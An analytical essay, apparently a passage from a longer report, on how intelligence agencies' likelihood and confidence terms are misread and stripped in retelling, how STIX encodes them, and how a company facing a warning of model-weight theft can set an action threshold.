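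Severity and self-interest therefore probably have opposite effects on how the chief executive reads "likely". A theft would be a catastrophe, which makes the word sound stronger, but a response would be very costly, which makes a weaker reading attractive. The net effect is unknown, because none of these experiments put both pressures on the same readers or tested readers with nearly as much to lose. Prior belief could strengthen or weaken the reading, and it will differ among the people at the table.

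## How "moderate confidence" and "low confidence" are misread

Readers tend to treat a confidence level as a second likelihood term. They raise their own probability estimate when they see "high confidence" and lower it when they see "low confidence", although the label officially describes how well supported the report's judgment is. Intelligence analysts make this mistake too, and a table of percentages does little to prevent it.

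### Experiments on confidence levels

*Probability and confidence* (Duke, 2023) reports three experiments with 275, 796 and 510 participants. In the first two, people read about three overseas military operations, translated the analysts' judgments into numbers, and said whether they supported approving or delaying each operation. One group saw only the words, and a second also had a table of likelihood terms. A third had a table whose ranges changed with the confidence level, so that "likely" could cover a wider range at low confidence than at high. A fourth saw such a range right after the word.

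The numbers helped people understand "likely" and similar terms, but not the confidence levels. Participants did not correctly adjust either the width of their own estimates or their decisions about the operations to the confidence level. Duke had more success in the third experiment by explaining where the analyst's uncertainty came from, which brought participants' approval of an operation more closely into line with the confidence level. Duke had also tried this in the second experiment but reports the improvement only for the third, so the result needs repeating.

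Irwin and Mandel found that a confidence term affected where readers placed their probability range more than how wide they made it. Suppose an executive takes "likely" to mean 60% to 80% and then learns that the agency has low confidence. The executive could reasonably widen the range to 50–90%, but it would be a mistake to lower the whole range, to 45–65% for example. The 41 intelligence analysts in the study also confused probability with confidence. Developer Y therefore can't assume that a former intelligence officer on its staff will read the label correctly, or that whoever wrote the warning used it correctly.

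A company with good evidence of its own can reasonably give less weight to an agency that admits its evidence is thin, and adjust the estimate accordingly. But the company's executives shouldn't then report the adjusted figure to the board as the agency's estimate.

People use assessments better when analysts separate the ideas that "confidence" combines. Friedman and Zeckhauser tested 223 military officers and civilian officials at the US National War College in 2016. Each participant considered three scenarios: a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a restriction on air travel. In the rescue scenario, analysts put the chance that the hostages were in a certain compound at either 60% or 75%. The analysts also stated how much reliable evidence they had, how much they disagreed, and whether more investigation could change their view. The statement about further investigation had its biggest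 effect on whether participants wanted to wait for more information, which is where it should matter most.

In a second experiment, 1,000 people recruited online made political forecasts and rated their confidence in each of the three senses on a five-point scale. They gave the same rating for all three only 17% of the time, and a quarter of the time the ratings differed by at least three points. An agency using one label for all three would lose a lot of information in such cases. An analyst quoted in ODNI's paper also suspected that the agencies were using one scale for ideas that need at least two.

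Of these readers, the War College officials are the most like a chief executive, because their work involves acting on other people's analysis. But they have had much more practice with this vocabulary, and their answers had no consequences.

### Mistaking confidence for probability

An executive who reads "moderate confidence" as about 50% might multiply that figure by the 65% that "likely" suggests and get 33%. The executive would then consider the break-in "unlikely" in ICD 203's terms, although the agency had judged it "likely".

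A dispute about Havana syndrome shows how far apart the two scales can be. This is the popular name for unexplained symptoms, such as vertigo and extreme headaches, that American diplomats in Cuba began to report in late 2016. The National Intelligence Council's *Updated Assessment of Anomalous Health Incidents, as of December 2024* (2025) set out the judgments of seven parts of the US intelligence community:

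| How many | Judgment | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Two | "Very unlikely" that a foreign adversary was responsible | Moderate to high |
| Three | "Very unlikely" that a foreign adversary was responsible | Moderate |
| One | "Roughly even chance" that a foreign actor had harmed a small number of the people affected with a new kind of weapon | Low |
| One | "Roughly even chance" that a foreign actor had developed a weapon that could have done this | Low |

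"Very unlikely" means 5% to 20%. A reader who took "moderate confidence" to mean a 50% chance might think the three agencies in the second row considered foreign involvement about as likely as not. That was closer to the view of the agency in the third row.

The last two rows show why "low confidence" can't mean "probably false". If the judgment that the chance is even were probably false, the real chance could be higher or lower, and the reader couldn't tell which. The two agencies meant that their grounds for saying "even" were weak. Michael Hayden likewise had low confidence in the judgment about Syria's reactor, though he was nearly certain it was true.

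People soon dropped the confidence levels when they retold the story. Lillis's CNN article, *Gabbard rescinds Biden-era intel assessments that were skeptical about ‘Havana Syndrome’*, summarised the assessment as the broader intelligence community's view that a foreign cause was very unlikely. Ingber's *Tulsi Gabbard rescinds the intelligence community's AHI assessments* gave much the same summary. Neither mentioned the confidence levels, or that two agencies had given even odds on narrower claims.

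In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, withdrew this assessment and an earlier one from 2023. According to Lillis, the accompanying memo alleged that the assessments left out relevant intelligence, suppressed alternative analysis and relied on an "absence of evidence". These are serious complaints about how the agencies reached "very unlikely", but they do not show that a foreign government was responsible. Lillis reported that it was unclear whether a new investigation would follow.

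In June 2025, the press reported a preliminary Defense Intelligence Agency assessment that American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites had set the country's program back by only months. Officials who rejected this conclusion pointed out that it carried "low confidence". The low rating was a good reason to wait for better evidence, but it didn't support the claim that the strikes had destroyed the program. An executive at Developer Y could similarly misread "low confidence that State X has the weights" as a finding that the weights are safe.

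### Mistaking "high confidence" for proof

Under the National Intelligence Council's definition, a high-confidence judgment can still be wrong, as the 2002 judgment about Iraq's weapons was. In *The World Is More Uncertain than You Think*, Friedman analysed more than 60,000 assessments by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. He found that the officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives, though two minutes of training made them significantly better. Friedman studied stated probabilities rather than confidence labels, but an analyst who is too sure of a judgment will probably also assign it too high a confidence level.

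Agencies can share a conclusion but disagree about whether it deserves high confidence. In January 2017 the CIA, FBI and NSA published their assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 US presidential election. They had high confidence that President Vladimir Putin had ordered a campaign to undermine trust in American democracy and damage Hillary Clinton. They also judged that Putin "aspired" to help Donald Trump win. OODA Loop's *Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections* reproduces their statement that all three agencies agreed with this judgment, the CIA and FBI with high confidence and the NSA with moderate confidence.

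The Week's headline, *CIA, FBI, NSA agree Putin tried to 'help President-elect Trump's election chances'*, was accurate but omitted that the NSA was less confident in this judgment than the other two agencies. *The Declassified Russian Hack Report* (2017), a post on the blog emptywheel, noted the difference on the day the agencies' report was published and suggested that it was largely why the judgment had its own paragraph.

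According to CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025), the first draft of the assessment combined three Russian goals in one finding. At a meeting on December 19, 2016, everyone accepted high confidence for the first two goals, which several good sources supported. The third, that Russia aimed to help Trump, relied mainly on one highly classified CIA report. The NSA and a few other participants objected to "high confidence" for that claim because the sources were few and uncorroborated, and another conclusion was possible. The drafters then separated it from the other two.

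Like that first draft, the sample warning gives one confidence level for several claims. Separate levels for the break-in and for State X's role would be more useful to Developer Y, which can change its passwords without knowing who broke in.

Later reviewers disagreed about the ratings. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* found the differing levels "justified and properly represented". The CIA reviewers concluded in 2025 that the claim had not merited high confidence and that the NSA's "moderate" was closer to the official standard. They seem right by the standard in the assessment's own annex, under which high confidence generally requires good information from multiple sources.

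The CIA reviewers did not conclude that the claim was false, however. They accepted that the classified report was credible and thought the drafters' interpretation best fitted the raw intelligence. But they criticised the drafters for omitting other credible reporting, which suggested that Putin was more ambivalent about who won. So the claim may still have been true, but the evidence for it was weaker than "high confidence" implied.

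### Reading the label as a sign of nerve or motive

Some readers take a confidence level as information about the analysts who chose it. They might read "moderate" as a sign that the analysts are timid or protecting themselves. Officially it means neither, but research on forecasters suggests why people make such inferences. According to the review article *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, people often take a confident forecast as a sign of expertise, though this backfires once they can check whether the forecaster was right.

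Some people instead take moderate confidence as a sign of expertise. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that people who scored low on a test of reflective thinking saw high confidence as a sign of expertise. More reflective people considered moderately confident advisers more expert, and tended to see high confidence as a sign of incompetence unless the situation itself was fairly certain. The advisers were not intelligence agencies, but two directors of Developer Y could still read "moderate confidence" and form opposite opinions of the agency, neither of which would be evidence about the break-in.

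Both sides could read motives into the 2017 split. The Senate Intelligence Committee noted that Michael Rogers, the NSA's director, had interviewed with Trump in November 2016 to be director of national intelligence. A suspicious reader could take the NSA's lower rating as a favour to Trump, but Rogers told the committee that the interview had "zero impact". On the other side, Gabbard later accused the Obama administration of having "manufactured" intelligence on Russia, according to WBHM's *Trump’s spy chief claims the Obama administration ‘manufactured’ intel on Russia*.

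Those who prepared the assessment consistently told the committee that analysts had faced no political pressure to reach particular conclusions, and the drafters told the CIA reviewers much the same. But the reviewers criticised John Brennan, then the CIA's director, for telling staff that the agency heads had reached a "strong consensus" before analysts from the different agencies had met to review the draft. The NSA's stated reasons are more useful than guesses about what Rogers wanted, because they concerned sources and corroboration, which anyone with access could check.

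Analysts' motives can still matter. Curlee argued in *What They Want to Hear* (July 2026) that intelligence staff were learning from firings and withdrawn security clearances that only silence would protect their jobs. Analysts in that position might well choose a safe label. Developer Y can't tell from the word "moderate" whether this happened, but it can ask what the rating is based on and check whether the answer includes any actual weaknesses in the evidence.

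### When two agencies give different levels

The agencies' published views on the origin of COVID-19 were hard to compare because they differed in both conclusion and confidence level. In 2021 four agencies leaned towards natural exposure to an infected animal with low confidence, and one leaned towards a laboratory accident with moderate confidence. Ranking the agencies by confidence and counting them lead to opposite conclusions, and neither method gives the probability of a laboratory accident. According to the public summary, the differences came largely from how the agencies weighed the intelligence, the scientific publications and the gaps in both.

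A developer could face a smaller version of this problem. Suppose two agencies both write that State X's hackers "likely" gained access to the systems holding Developer Y's weights, the first with moderate confidence and the second with low confidence. An executive who does not want to take systems offline can truthfully tell the board that one agency has only low confidence. The split could have at least three explanations:

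| Explanation | What the agencies would say if asked |
|---|---|
| Different criteria | Both have read the same reports and put the chance at about 65%, but the second gives a lower rating whenever the attackers could have planted the evidence |
| Different evidence | The first has a report from an informant that the second has never seen |
| Different claims | The first is rating the break-in, and the second is rating the link to State X |

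If only the criteria differ, the lower label is no reason to think a break-in is less likely. A difference in criteria is a plausible explanation because agencies have used different criteria for the same three labels. Courts have a similar problem with witnesses. *Confidence lexicon* (2026), a study of eyewitness testimony, notes that witnesses vary considerably in what they mean by the same expression of confidence, and that the people evaluating them vary in how they interpret it.

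If the agencies have different evidence, the executive may be citing the one that knows less. The second agency might raise its rating if it saw the informant's report. It might also know that the informant has lied before, in which case the first agency should lower its own rating. *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, 2026) makes a difference in evidence more plausible, because it reports that sharing across the federal government had slowed and in some cases temporarily stopped.

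It can also be hard to tell whether agencies differ in their access to evidence or in their criteria for confidence. Some CIA drafters of the 2017 assessment had known about the key report through a special group that Brennan set up in July 2016, but most other participants first learned of it at the December meeting. Rogers wrote to Brennan afterwards that the NSA's analysts were not "fully comfortable" with the time they had been given. Both agencies had seen the report by then, but some of the CIA's drafters had had much longer to consider it.

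Developer Y could find out more by putting the same questions to both agencies:

- What probability would you give, as a number? If both answer 65%, they agree about the odds.
- Which part of the sentence does your confidence level apply to? The answer would reveal whether they are rating different claims.
- Have you seen everything the other agency used, and for how long? An agency may be able to answer this without describing the material.
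- What would raise your rating by one level? "A second source" points to a gap in the evidence. "Nothing, because State X is so good at deception" points to a strict criterion.

The company should ask early, because disagreement among analysts can delay a decision even when waiting is unlikely to help. In Friedman and Zeckhauser's experiment, some officials read that further investigation was unlikely to change the analysts' assessment. Their support for delay averaged 4.3 on a seven-point scale when the analysts largely agreed, and 5.0 when the analysts disagreed significantly. Perhaps the officials hoped that the analysts would settle their differences. At Developer Y, two agencies with different criteria could keep disagreeing indefinitely, and waiting for them to agree would give any hackers still inside its systems more time to copy the weights.

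## How the wording changes between the analyst and the executive

Several people may rewrite a warning about weight theft before it reaches a chief executive. The agency removes secrets, a briefer explains the text aloud, the company's security chief summarises it, a lawyer edits the summary, and somebody fits it onto a slide for the board. Each has sensible reasons for making changes, but the description of the sources is probably cut first, and "moderate confidence" means very little without it.

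### Six versions of one warning

The table shows the sample warning at each of these steps. All the wording is invented, including the classified text that the warning might be based on.

| Version | Wording | What has disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Classified assessment | "We assess that hackers working for State X likely gained access in March to systems holding Developer Y's weights. We have moderate confidence in this judgment. Our only informant has a good record on other subjects but heard this from a colleague. We have not seen Developer Y's logs. One agency doubts the link to State X." | |
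| Version cleared for release | "We assess that hackers working for State X likely gained access this spring to systems holding Developer Y's weights. We have moderate confidence in this judgment." | The informant, the missing logs, the dissent and the month |
| Oral briefing | "State X's people probably got into the systems where you keep your weights. We're fairly confident about it." | The official terms, and the date |
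| Security chief's summary | "The government says State X got into our weight systems. We are searching the logs." | Every sign of doubt |
| Lawyer's edit | "We have received unconfirmed information about possible unauthorised access to certain systems." | State X, the weights and the odds |
| Board slide | "Possible theft of model weights (unconfirmed)" | The fact that the agency wrote about access, not theft |

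The briefing and the security chief's summary make the break-in sound more certain, and the lawyer's edit makes it sound less certain, but these changes do not cancel out. The directors end up with the word "possible", which gives no odds, for an event the agency never said was likely.

Once one rewriter drops a detail, later rewriters who never saw it can't restore it. If each of the five rewriters had an 80% chance of keeping the description of the sources, it would reach the board only about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). The 80% is a guess, and it is probably too high for the agency's own editors, whose job is to protect sources.

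### Clearing a text for release

The best-documented case of a lost qualifier is the white paper on Iraq's weapons that the CIA published in October 2002. The classified estimate from the same month said, "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" of four chemical agents. In the white paper this became "Baghdad has begun renewed production", according to an account that Global Policy Forum reproduces. The white paper also left out the admission that "we have little specific information" on Iraq's chemical weapons stockpile.

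The Senate Intelligence Committee compared the two texts in 2004 and concluded that the white paper had misrepresented the agencies' judgments to the public. The Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* adds that in one case the public version included threatening language absent from the classified one. The committee also found, in conclusions reposted by Progress Pond, that the white paper did not name the dissenting agencies and entirely omitted a dissent about Iraq's drones. In both cases, the dissenters were widely regarded as the leading experts on the question.

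The National Security Archive's *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings* points to a draft of the white paper that long pre-dated the estimate, so the common description of the white paper as a shortened version of the estimate is not quite right. Some of its sentences may never have had a qualifier to delete. Developer Y could have a similar problem if an agency added new intelligence to an old public advisory.

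Restoring the qualifiers would not have made the white paper reliable. The classified estimate had plenty of them, but the committee found that it still failed to explain to policymakers how uncertain its judgments were (Paul Kerr, *IRAQ INTELLIGENCE FAILURES*, 2004). The estimate also used confidence levels without defining them. Readers need the analysts' reasons for being unsure, which a qualifier such as "we assess" does not give.

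Britain published its own dossier on Iraq's weapons in September 2002. The Joint Intelligence Committee, which writes the British government's main intelligence assessments, had warned about the limits of the intelligence. The inquiry led by Lord Butler found that the dossier did not make those limits clear enough and called this a "serious weakness", as Disarmament Diplomacy reported. Butler found that the dossier's judgments went to, but not beyond, the outer limits of the available intelligence. A summary by the think tank BASIC (2018) adds that he found no deliberate attempt to mislead.

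So a text can mislead even if every sentence in it is defensible. The dossier misled partly because it reused cautious assessments written for military planners, who need to prepare for the worst. A warning to a developer will probably also be cautious, since the agency would rather raise a false alarm than miss a theft. A sentence from that warning could then mislead investors if the company copied it into a public filing.

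The Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), known as the Butler report, shows how much the description of a source can matter. In mid-September 2002 the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) issued a report, attributed to "a new source on trial", that Iraq was producing chemical and biological agents. The report came too late for the Joint Intelligence Committee's assessment of September 9, but it gave the drafters of the dossier significant assurance that production was under way. MI6 withdrew the report in July 2003 because it no longer trusted the chain of people behind it. The man who had supposedly supplied the information denied doing so.

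Anyone who read the words "on trial" had a reason to be careful. The public saw only a more confident dossier. The Committee of Privy Counsellors found similar weaknesses behind other reports:

- One of the two most important sources could only pass on what his contacts told him about chemical and biological weapons.
- The other quoted a new informant with links to opposition groups. MI6 properly included a caution about this, and later came to doubt the informant seriously.
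- Two further sources held up after the war, and their reports had been less worrying than those of the sources now in doubt.

The two governments were making a public case against Iraq. An agency that warns Developer Y in private has much less reason to exaggerate, but it has at least as much reason to hide its sources, so this kind of loss seems likely to affect its warnings too.

### The briefing

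Briefings tend to leave out the standard cautions that analysts put in writing. Four former senior intelligence officers, working under contract, reviewed the US intelligence agencies' overall performance on Iraq in *Issues for the US Intelligence Community* (Kerr, Wolfe et al., 2005). They concluded that daily briefings and other high-level contacts had influenced policy in ways that went beyond the written analysis. They judged that personal contact, "unfettered by the formal caveats", had probably made the conclusions sound more certain than the facts justified.

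The word "probably" matters because the group did not record briefings or test what officials remembered from them, so the claim is an informed opinion. It is plausible, though, because a briefer who repeated "with moderate confidence" after every sentence would sound absurd, and one who answers quickly sounds knowledgeable. Kerr and colleagues also observed that the agencies' quick, assured answers suggested more knowledge than the agencies had.

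They also found that American reports often described the same source in different ways, which led analysts to think that more people had confirmed a claim than actually had. Developer Y could make this mistake if an agency and a private security firm both warned it about State X. Both warnings might come from one informant, whom the agency calls "a person with access" and the firm calls "a regional contact". If each sender removes even these descriptions, the company cannot begin to check whether the warnings share a source.

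Repetition can have a similar effect. Kerr and colleagues thought that the agencies' failure to question their basic assumptions had hastened "the conversion of heavily qualified judgments into accepted fact". At Developer Y, the directors might start a board meeting from the minutes of the last one and discuss how State X got in without asking again whether it did.

### Inside the company

No published study seems to have followed an intelligence warning through a company, so this account of the last three steps is based on reasoning. The security chief's job is to find any intruder, and for that it makes sense to assume there is one. A summary that starts "State X got into our weight systems" helps the team know what to look for, but it gives the chief executive a false impression of what the agency said.

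The lawyer worries that an email with the sentence "State X likely has access to our weights" could turn up in a lawsuit. A careful lawyer may want to avoid the word "likely" in particular, because of its meaning in American accounting rules. "Unconfirmed" and "possible" are safer and true, but they would be just as true if the agency had put the chance at 5%.

The agency's "likely" referred to access, and in the earlier example possession of a usable copy was much less probable. Whoever makes the board slide has room for perhaps ten words, knows which "certain systems" the lawyer meant, and may be tempted to write "theft" because the directors fear it most. A director who then asks how likely theft is may hear "the agency says likely".

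The company can avoid much of this by attaching the agency's exact words, which take up two sentences, to every later version. A director can then see that the agency wrote "gained access", although the two sentences won't restore the mentions of the informant or the missing logs.

### How the press retold one "likely"

The joint advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI published on September 8, 2026 can be compared with its retellings. The advisory accuses six Chinese companies of distilling American models but does not allege that anyone took weights.

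The executive summary opens its account of the six companies with the phrase "Likely with Chinese government awareness". The section on attribution repeats the idea as "Likely with the knowledge of the Chinese government". In both sentences, "likely" applies only to what Beijing knew. The agencies state other claims as plain facts:

- DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens (pieces of text) from American models.
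- Moonshot AI used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model.
- The companies spread their requests over several providers on purpose, to avoid detection.
- Distillation is the core of their development strategy rather than a supplement to it.
- DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading.

American developers could have seen the requests in their own records, but calling distillation the "core" of a strategy is a judgment about what would have happened without it. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but they give the inference no likelihood term, and the executive summary contains no confidence level.

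An unhedged statement is not always more reliable than a hedged one. NSA, CISA and FBI say that DeepSeek distilled several models between late 2024 and mid-2025, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025. Either the dates or the list of models must be slightly wrong. The mistake casts little doubt on the main accusation, but a reader who trusted every sentence without a "likely" would have missed it.

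Most news reports, including CyberInsider's, kept the word "likely". MeriTalk kept it too, writing that the agencies "assessed" that the activity likely occurred with the government's awareness. But some headlines named China as the culprit instead of the companies. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* does this in its headline and first sentence, then names the companies and includes "likely" in the next paragraph. Townsend (2026) also names China in its headline, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*. "China" can be shorthand for Chinese companies, but someone who reads only the headline could easily take it to mean the government.

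CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* went further, reporting that political leaders in Beijing "tacitly encouraged but not directed" the practice. Neither of the two "likely" sentences mentions encouragement or direction, and a government can know about something without encouraging it. The article also dropped the doubt about whether Beijing knew.

WaterISAC (2026) weakened the claims in a notice for water utilities, writing that the agencies "allege" the extraction, which they had stated as fact. The word is reasonable for an organisation that cannot check the claim itself, but it presents the well-documented requests as no more certain than the guess about Beijing.

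These cases come from a handful of articles, not a systematic count. The reporters also had the advisory in front of them and could link to it, unlike colleagues who retell a private briefing. Even so, the cases suggest that Developer Y should check the subject and verb of a retold warning as carefully as its likelihood term, because a retelling can keep "likely" while changing "companies" to "China" and "aware" to "encouraged".

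An April 2026 White House memo on the same subject was worded quite differently. It was signed by Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and did not concern weight theft either. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), the memo says the government has information indicating that foreign entities, mainly based in China, were running distillation campaigns. Defense One (2026) reported in April that the memo did not name any companies.

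"Has information indicating" describes what is in the government's files. The phrase would be true whether the government had a single weak report or overwhelming proof. It doesn't indicate how likely the claim is or whether analysts believe the information. In a post on X, Kratsios left out the phrase and wrote that the foreign entities "are using tens of thousands of proxies".

The memo put this phrase in front of its main accusation. Five months later, the three agencies stated the same accusation as fact and used "likely" only for the claim that Beijing was aware. An outsider can't tell from the wording whether the agencies had better evidence by then or the writers had different habits.

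Some news reports changed the memo's meaning more than anyone changed the advisory's. Newsday kept the phrase "principally based in China". Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* opened with "China-backed actors", which changes a statement about location into one about sponsorship, although it later wrote "mostly China-based". Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* said foreign entities were "cracking into" American networks to extract models, which is much closer to weight theft than to distillation. An executive who read it might search for an intruder, even though the memo was about people sending questions to a model.

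### How software encodes certainty

Security teams also receive warnings as files that their software can read. *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (FBI, CISA, NSA and NCSC-UK, October 2026), an advisory on a different campaign, came with technical traces of the hackers in STIX format. The standards body OASIS maintains STIX so that organisations can exchange information about cyber threats automatically.

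OASIS's *STIX Version 2.1 Errata 01* (2025) provides one optional "confidence" number, from 0 to 100, that represents how confident the creator is that the data are correct. An appendix converts the number into several sets of words, including low/medium/high and the likelihood terms of ICD 203. Software that shows the number in one of these sets must use the official conversion. Likelihood terms and confidence levels therefore share one scale, although ICD 203 keeps them in separate sentences.

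The sample warning contains a likelihood term and a confidence level, so the sender has to choose a number for the pair:

| Number in the file | Where it comes from | Shown in ICD 203 terms | Shown as a level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Standard value for "medium" | Roughly even chance | Medium |
| 65 | The agency's own estimate | Likely | Medium |
| 70 | Standard value for "likely" | Likely | High |

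If a sender encodes "moderate confidence" as 50, readers whose screens show ICD 203 terms will see lower odds than the sender meant. If the sender encodes "likely" as 70 instead, readers whose screens show confidence levels will see "high". Encoding the judgment as 65 gives the right label on both screens, but only because the ranges for "likely" and "medium" happen to overlap from 60 to 69.

Many ordinary judgments have no such number. "Very unlikely" runs from 10 to 19 on this scale, and all of those values count as "low" confidence. None of the seven judgments in the National Intelligence Council's assessment of Havana syndrome would fit, because each combined "very unlikely" with moderate or higher confidence, or "roughly even chance" with low confidence. "Low confidence" has a standard value of 15, which appears in ICD 203 terms as "very unlikely". Software that follows the rules therefore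 reproduces the mistake human readers make when they take "low confidence" to mean "probably false".

The conversion also changes ICD 203's percentages. "Likely" starts at 60 in STIX rather than 55, so if an agency put the chance of a break-in at 57% and entered 57, its "likely" would become "roughly even chance".

Errors can build up as files pass between programs. EclecticIQ's *STIX 2.1 Common Properties* documents a commercial platform that reads any number from 70 to 100 as "high" and exports "high" as 85. Suppose the agency sends "likely" as 70, and a security firm passes the file through this platform on its way to Developer Y. The company receives 85, which its own software may display as "very likely", even though nobody has made a new judgment and each program has followed the standard.

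People who worked on STIX raised this sort of problem early. In a 2016 mailing list discussion (Keirstead, 2016), Dave Cridland objected that no single score could represent the Admiralty Code, which grades a source's reliability with a letter and the information's credibility with a number. Keirstead expected that STIX would need several measures but wanted to address them one at a time. Alexandre Dulaunoy pointed out in another message that people also regularly used ICD 203's likelihood scale (OASIS, 2016). In 2017 Kelley circulated a proposal for one number with conversions to the other scales, and the 2025 version of STIX still works that way.

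The single number made the format simpler and is a reasonable way for a program to sort a thousand suspicious addresses quickly. But here too, the description of the source is lost. The security company dogesec notes that the standard conversion covers only the Admiralty Code's number for credibility, so the letter for the source's reliability has no standard place in the file. *Expressing confidence/estimative probability in an analysis*, a guide for people who share threat data, warns that reports often lack any overall confidence level.

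STIX improves on the sample warning in one way, by letting the sender give a separate number to each part of a report, including the links between parts. The agency could enter 90 for the link between the hackers and Developer Y, and 55 for the link between the hackers and State X.

A sender could also put the agency's full wording in a text note and use the number only for confidence, or add an extra field for likelihood. But a text note only helps if someone at Developer Y opens it, and the recipient's software is allowed to ignore fields it does not recognise.

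## How probable theft must be before a company should act

Developer Y should act when the probability of theft, multiplied by the loss that acting would avoid, is greater than the cost of acting. The probability at which the two are equal is the action threshold. It can be far below 50%, so an expensive response can make sense even when theft is unlikely.

### Deriving the threshold

The rule comes from research on weather forecasts. *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?* (Jewson, Scher and Messori, 2020) explains it with the example of an organiser who may have to cancel Saturday's event. Cancelling costs C in any weather. Going ahead costs nothing in good weather and L in bad weather, so if the chance of bad weather is p, going ahead costs p × L on average. Cancelling is cheaper when p × L is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/L.

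In an invented example, the chance that State X has a complete, usable copy of Developer Y's weights is 26%, based on the earlier calculation about access and copying. A full response costs $60 million and would avoid $400 million of losses if the theft is real.

| | State X has the weights | State X does not have them |
|---|---|---|
| Developer Y responds | Pays $60 million | Pays $60 million |
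| Developer Y does nothing | Loses $400 million | Loses nothing |

Responding costs $60 million and an unanswered theft costs $400 million, so responding is worthwhile when the probability of theft is above 60 / 400 = 0.15, or 15%. At 26%, doing nothing costs an average of 0.26 × $400 million = $104 million, so acting at once saves an average of $104 million − $60 million = $44 million.

The $400 million includes only losses that a response could still prevent. No response can retrieve a stolen copy, but Developer Y might stop hackers who are still inside its systems from taking its next model, or give partners time to prepare for attacks that use the stolen one. A board that instead divides $60 million by what it believes the weights are worth, say $10 billion, will get a threshold of 0.6% and respond to almost any warning.

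The rule also treats a loss of $400 million as 400 times as bad as a loss of $1 million. A company that might not survive the larger loss should probably set a lower threshold.

### Why "likely" is the wrong cut-off

In ICD 203, "likely" starts at 55%. Developer Y should wait for that probability only if a response would cost 55% of the loss it would avoid, which is $220 million in the example, not $60 million. Even the whole "unlikely" band (20% to 45%) is above Developer Y's threshold, so the company should spend the $60 million even if an agency correctly calls the theft unlikely.

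The probability at which doctors start treatment differs from one disease to another. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of malaria, which can kill quickly, so doctors may treat it even when it is not very probable. They want to be nearly certain that a suspicious spot on a lung is cancer before they start chemotherapy, because the treatment does so much harm.

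OpenAI made a decision of this kind in April 2026, after a compromise of Axios, a third-party software library. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), an automated process had run a malicious version of the library while it had access to the certificate that identifies Mac apps as genuine OpenAI software. The company concluded that the certificate was "likely not successfully exfiltrated" but replaced it anyway, which required everyone using OpenAI's Mac apps to update them.

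OpenAI published neither a probability nor a cost, but a low threshold would explain its choice, since a thief with the certificate could have passed off malicious software as ChatGPT. Revoking a certificate makes a stolen copy nearly useless and so avoids most of the loss. Developer Y cannot revoke its weights, so its response would avoid a smaller share of the loss, and its threshold is therefore higher.

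Responding can be right even when most alarms are false. Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, assumed that ignoring a real intrusion costs 500 times as much as responding to a false alarm. Their data came from a test that imitated a day's traffic at an air force base, with 43 attempted intrusions in 660,000 network sessions. At its best setting, the detector catches 72% of intrusions and raises a false alarm in 15 of every 100,000 harmless sessions, which gives about 31 real alarms and 99 false ones. Only 24% of the alarms are real, but responding to all of them still has the lowest expected cost.

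### Acting now or investigating first

Suppose Developer Y can find out for certain whether the theft is real by spending $3 million on an investigation before it decides whether to respond. If the theft is real, which has a 26% probability, the company responds and gains $400 million − $60 million = $340 million. Otherwise it pays only for the investigation. If the delay causes no losses, investigating first has an expected value of 0.26 × $340 million − $3 million = $85.4 million.

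That is $41.4 million more than acting at once. The gain comes from the 74% chance that there was no theft, in which case the $60 million would have been wasted.

Now suppose that the hackers are still at work and the delay halves the loss the company can still avoid, to $200 million. Investigating first is then worth 0.26 × ($200 million − $60 million) − $3 million = $33.4 million, which is $10.6 million less than acting at once. The two options are worth the same when the delay reduces the avoidable loss by about 40%. So it matters a good deal whether the hackers still have access. If they copied the weights in March and left, two more weeks may change little.

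In medicine, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for this sort of choice. Below the lower one, a doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing. The same method gives these ranges for Developer Y:

| Best choice | If waiting costs nothing | If waiting halves the avoidable loss |
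|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Below 0.9% | Below 2.1% |
| Investigate first | 0.9% to 95% | 2.1% to 22% |
| Act at once | Above 95% | Above 22% |

Few investigations would show for certain whether a theft occurred. In the next table, a $3 million search of the logs never raises a false alarm but may miss a real theft. Waiting costs nothing, and acting at once is still worth $44 million.

| Share of real thefts the search would find | Chance of theft if it finds nothing | What to do if it finds nothing | Value of searching first |
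|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.4% | Do not respond | $76.6 million |
| 50% | 14.9% | Do not respond, though it is very close | $41.2 million |
| 10% | 24% | Respond anyway | $41 million |

The search must find at least about 53% of real thefts to be worth doing. In the bottom row, Developer Y would respond whatever the search found, so the search adds $3 million in costs without changing the decision.

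A confidence level could help Developer Y decide whether to investigate further before acting, if it reflects what Friedman and Zeckhauser call responsiveness, meaning how much the 26% estimate could still change. It should not affect the threshold itself, because Developer Y would compare 26% with 15% whether the agency's confidence was high or low. If good logs exist that nobody has searched, the company may be in the top row and should look first, provided that the delay would do little harm. If there is little left to find, it is in the bottom row and should act now.

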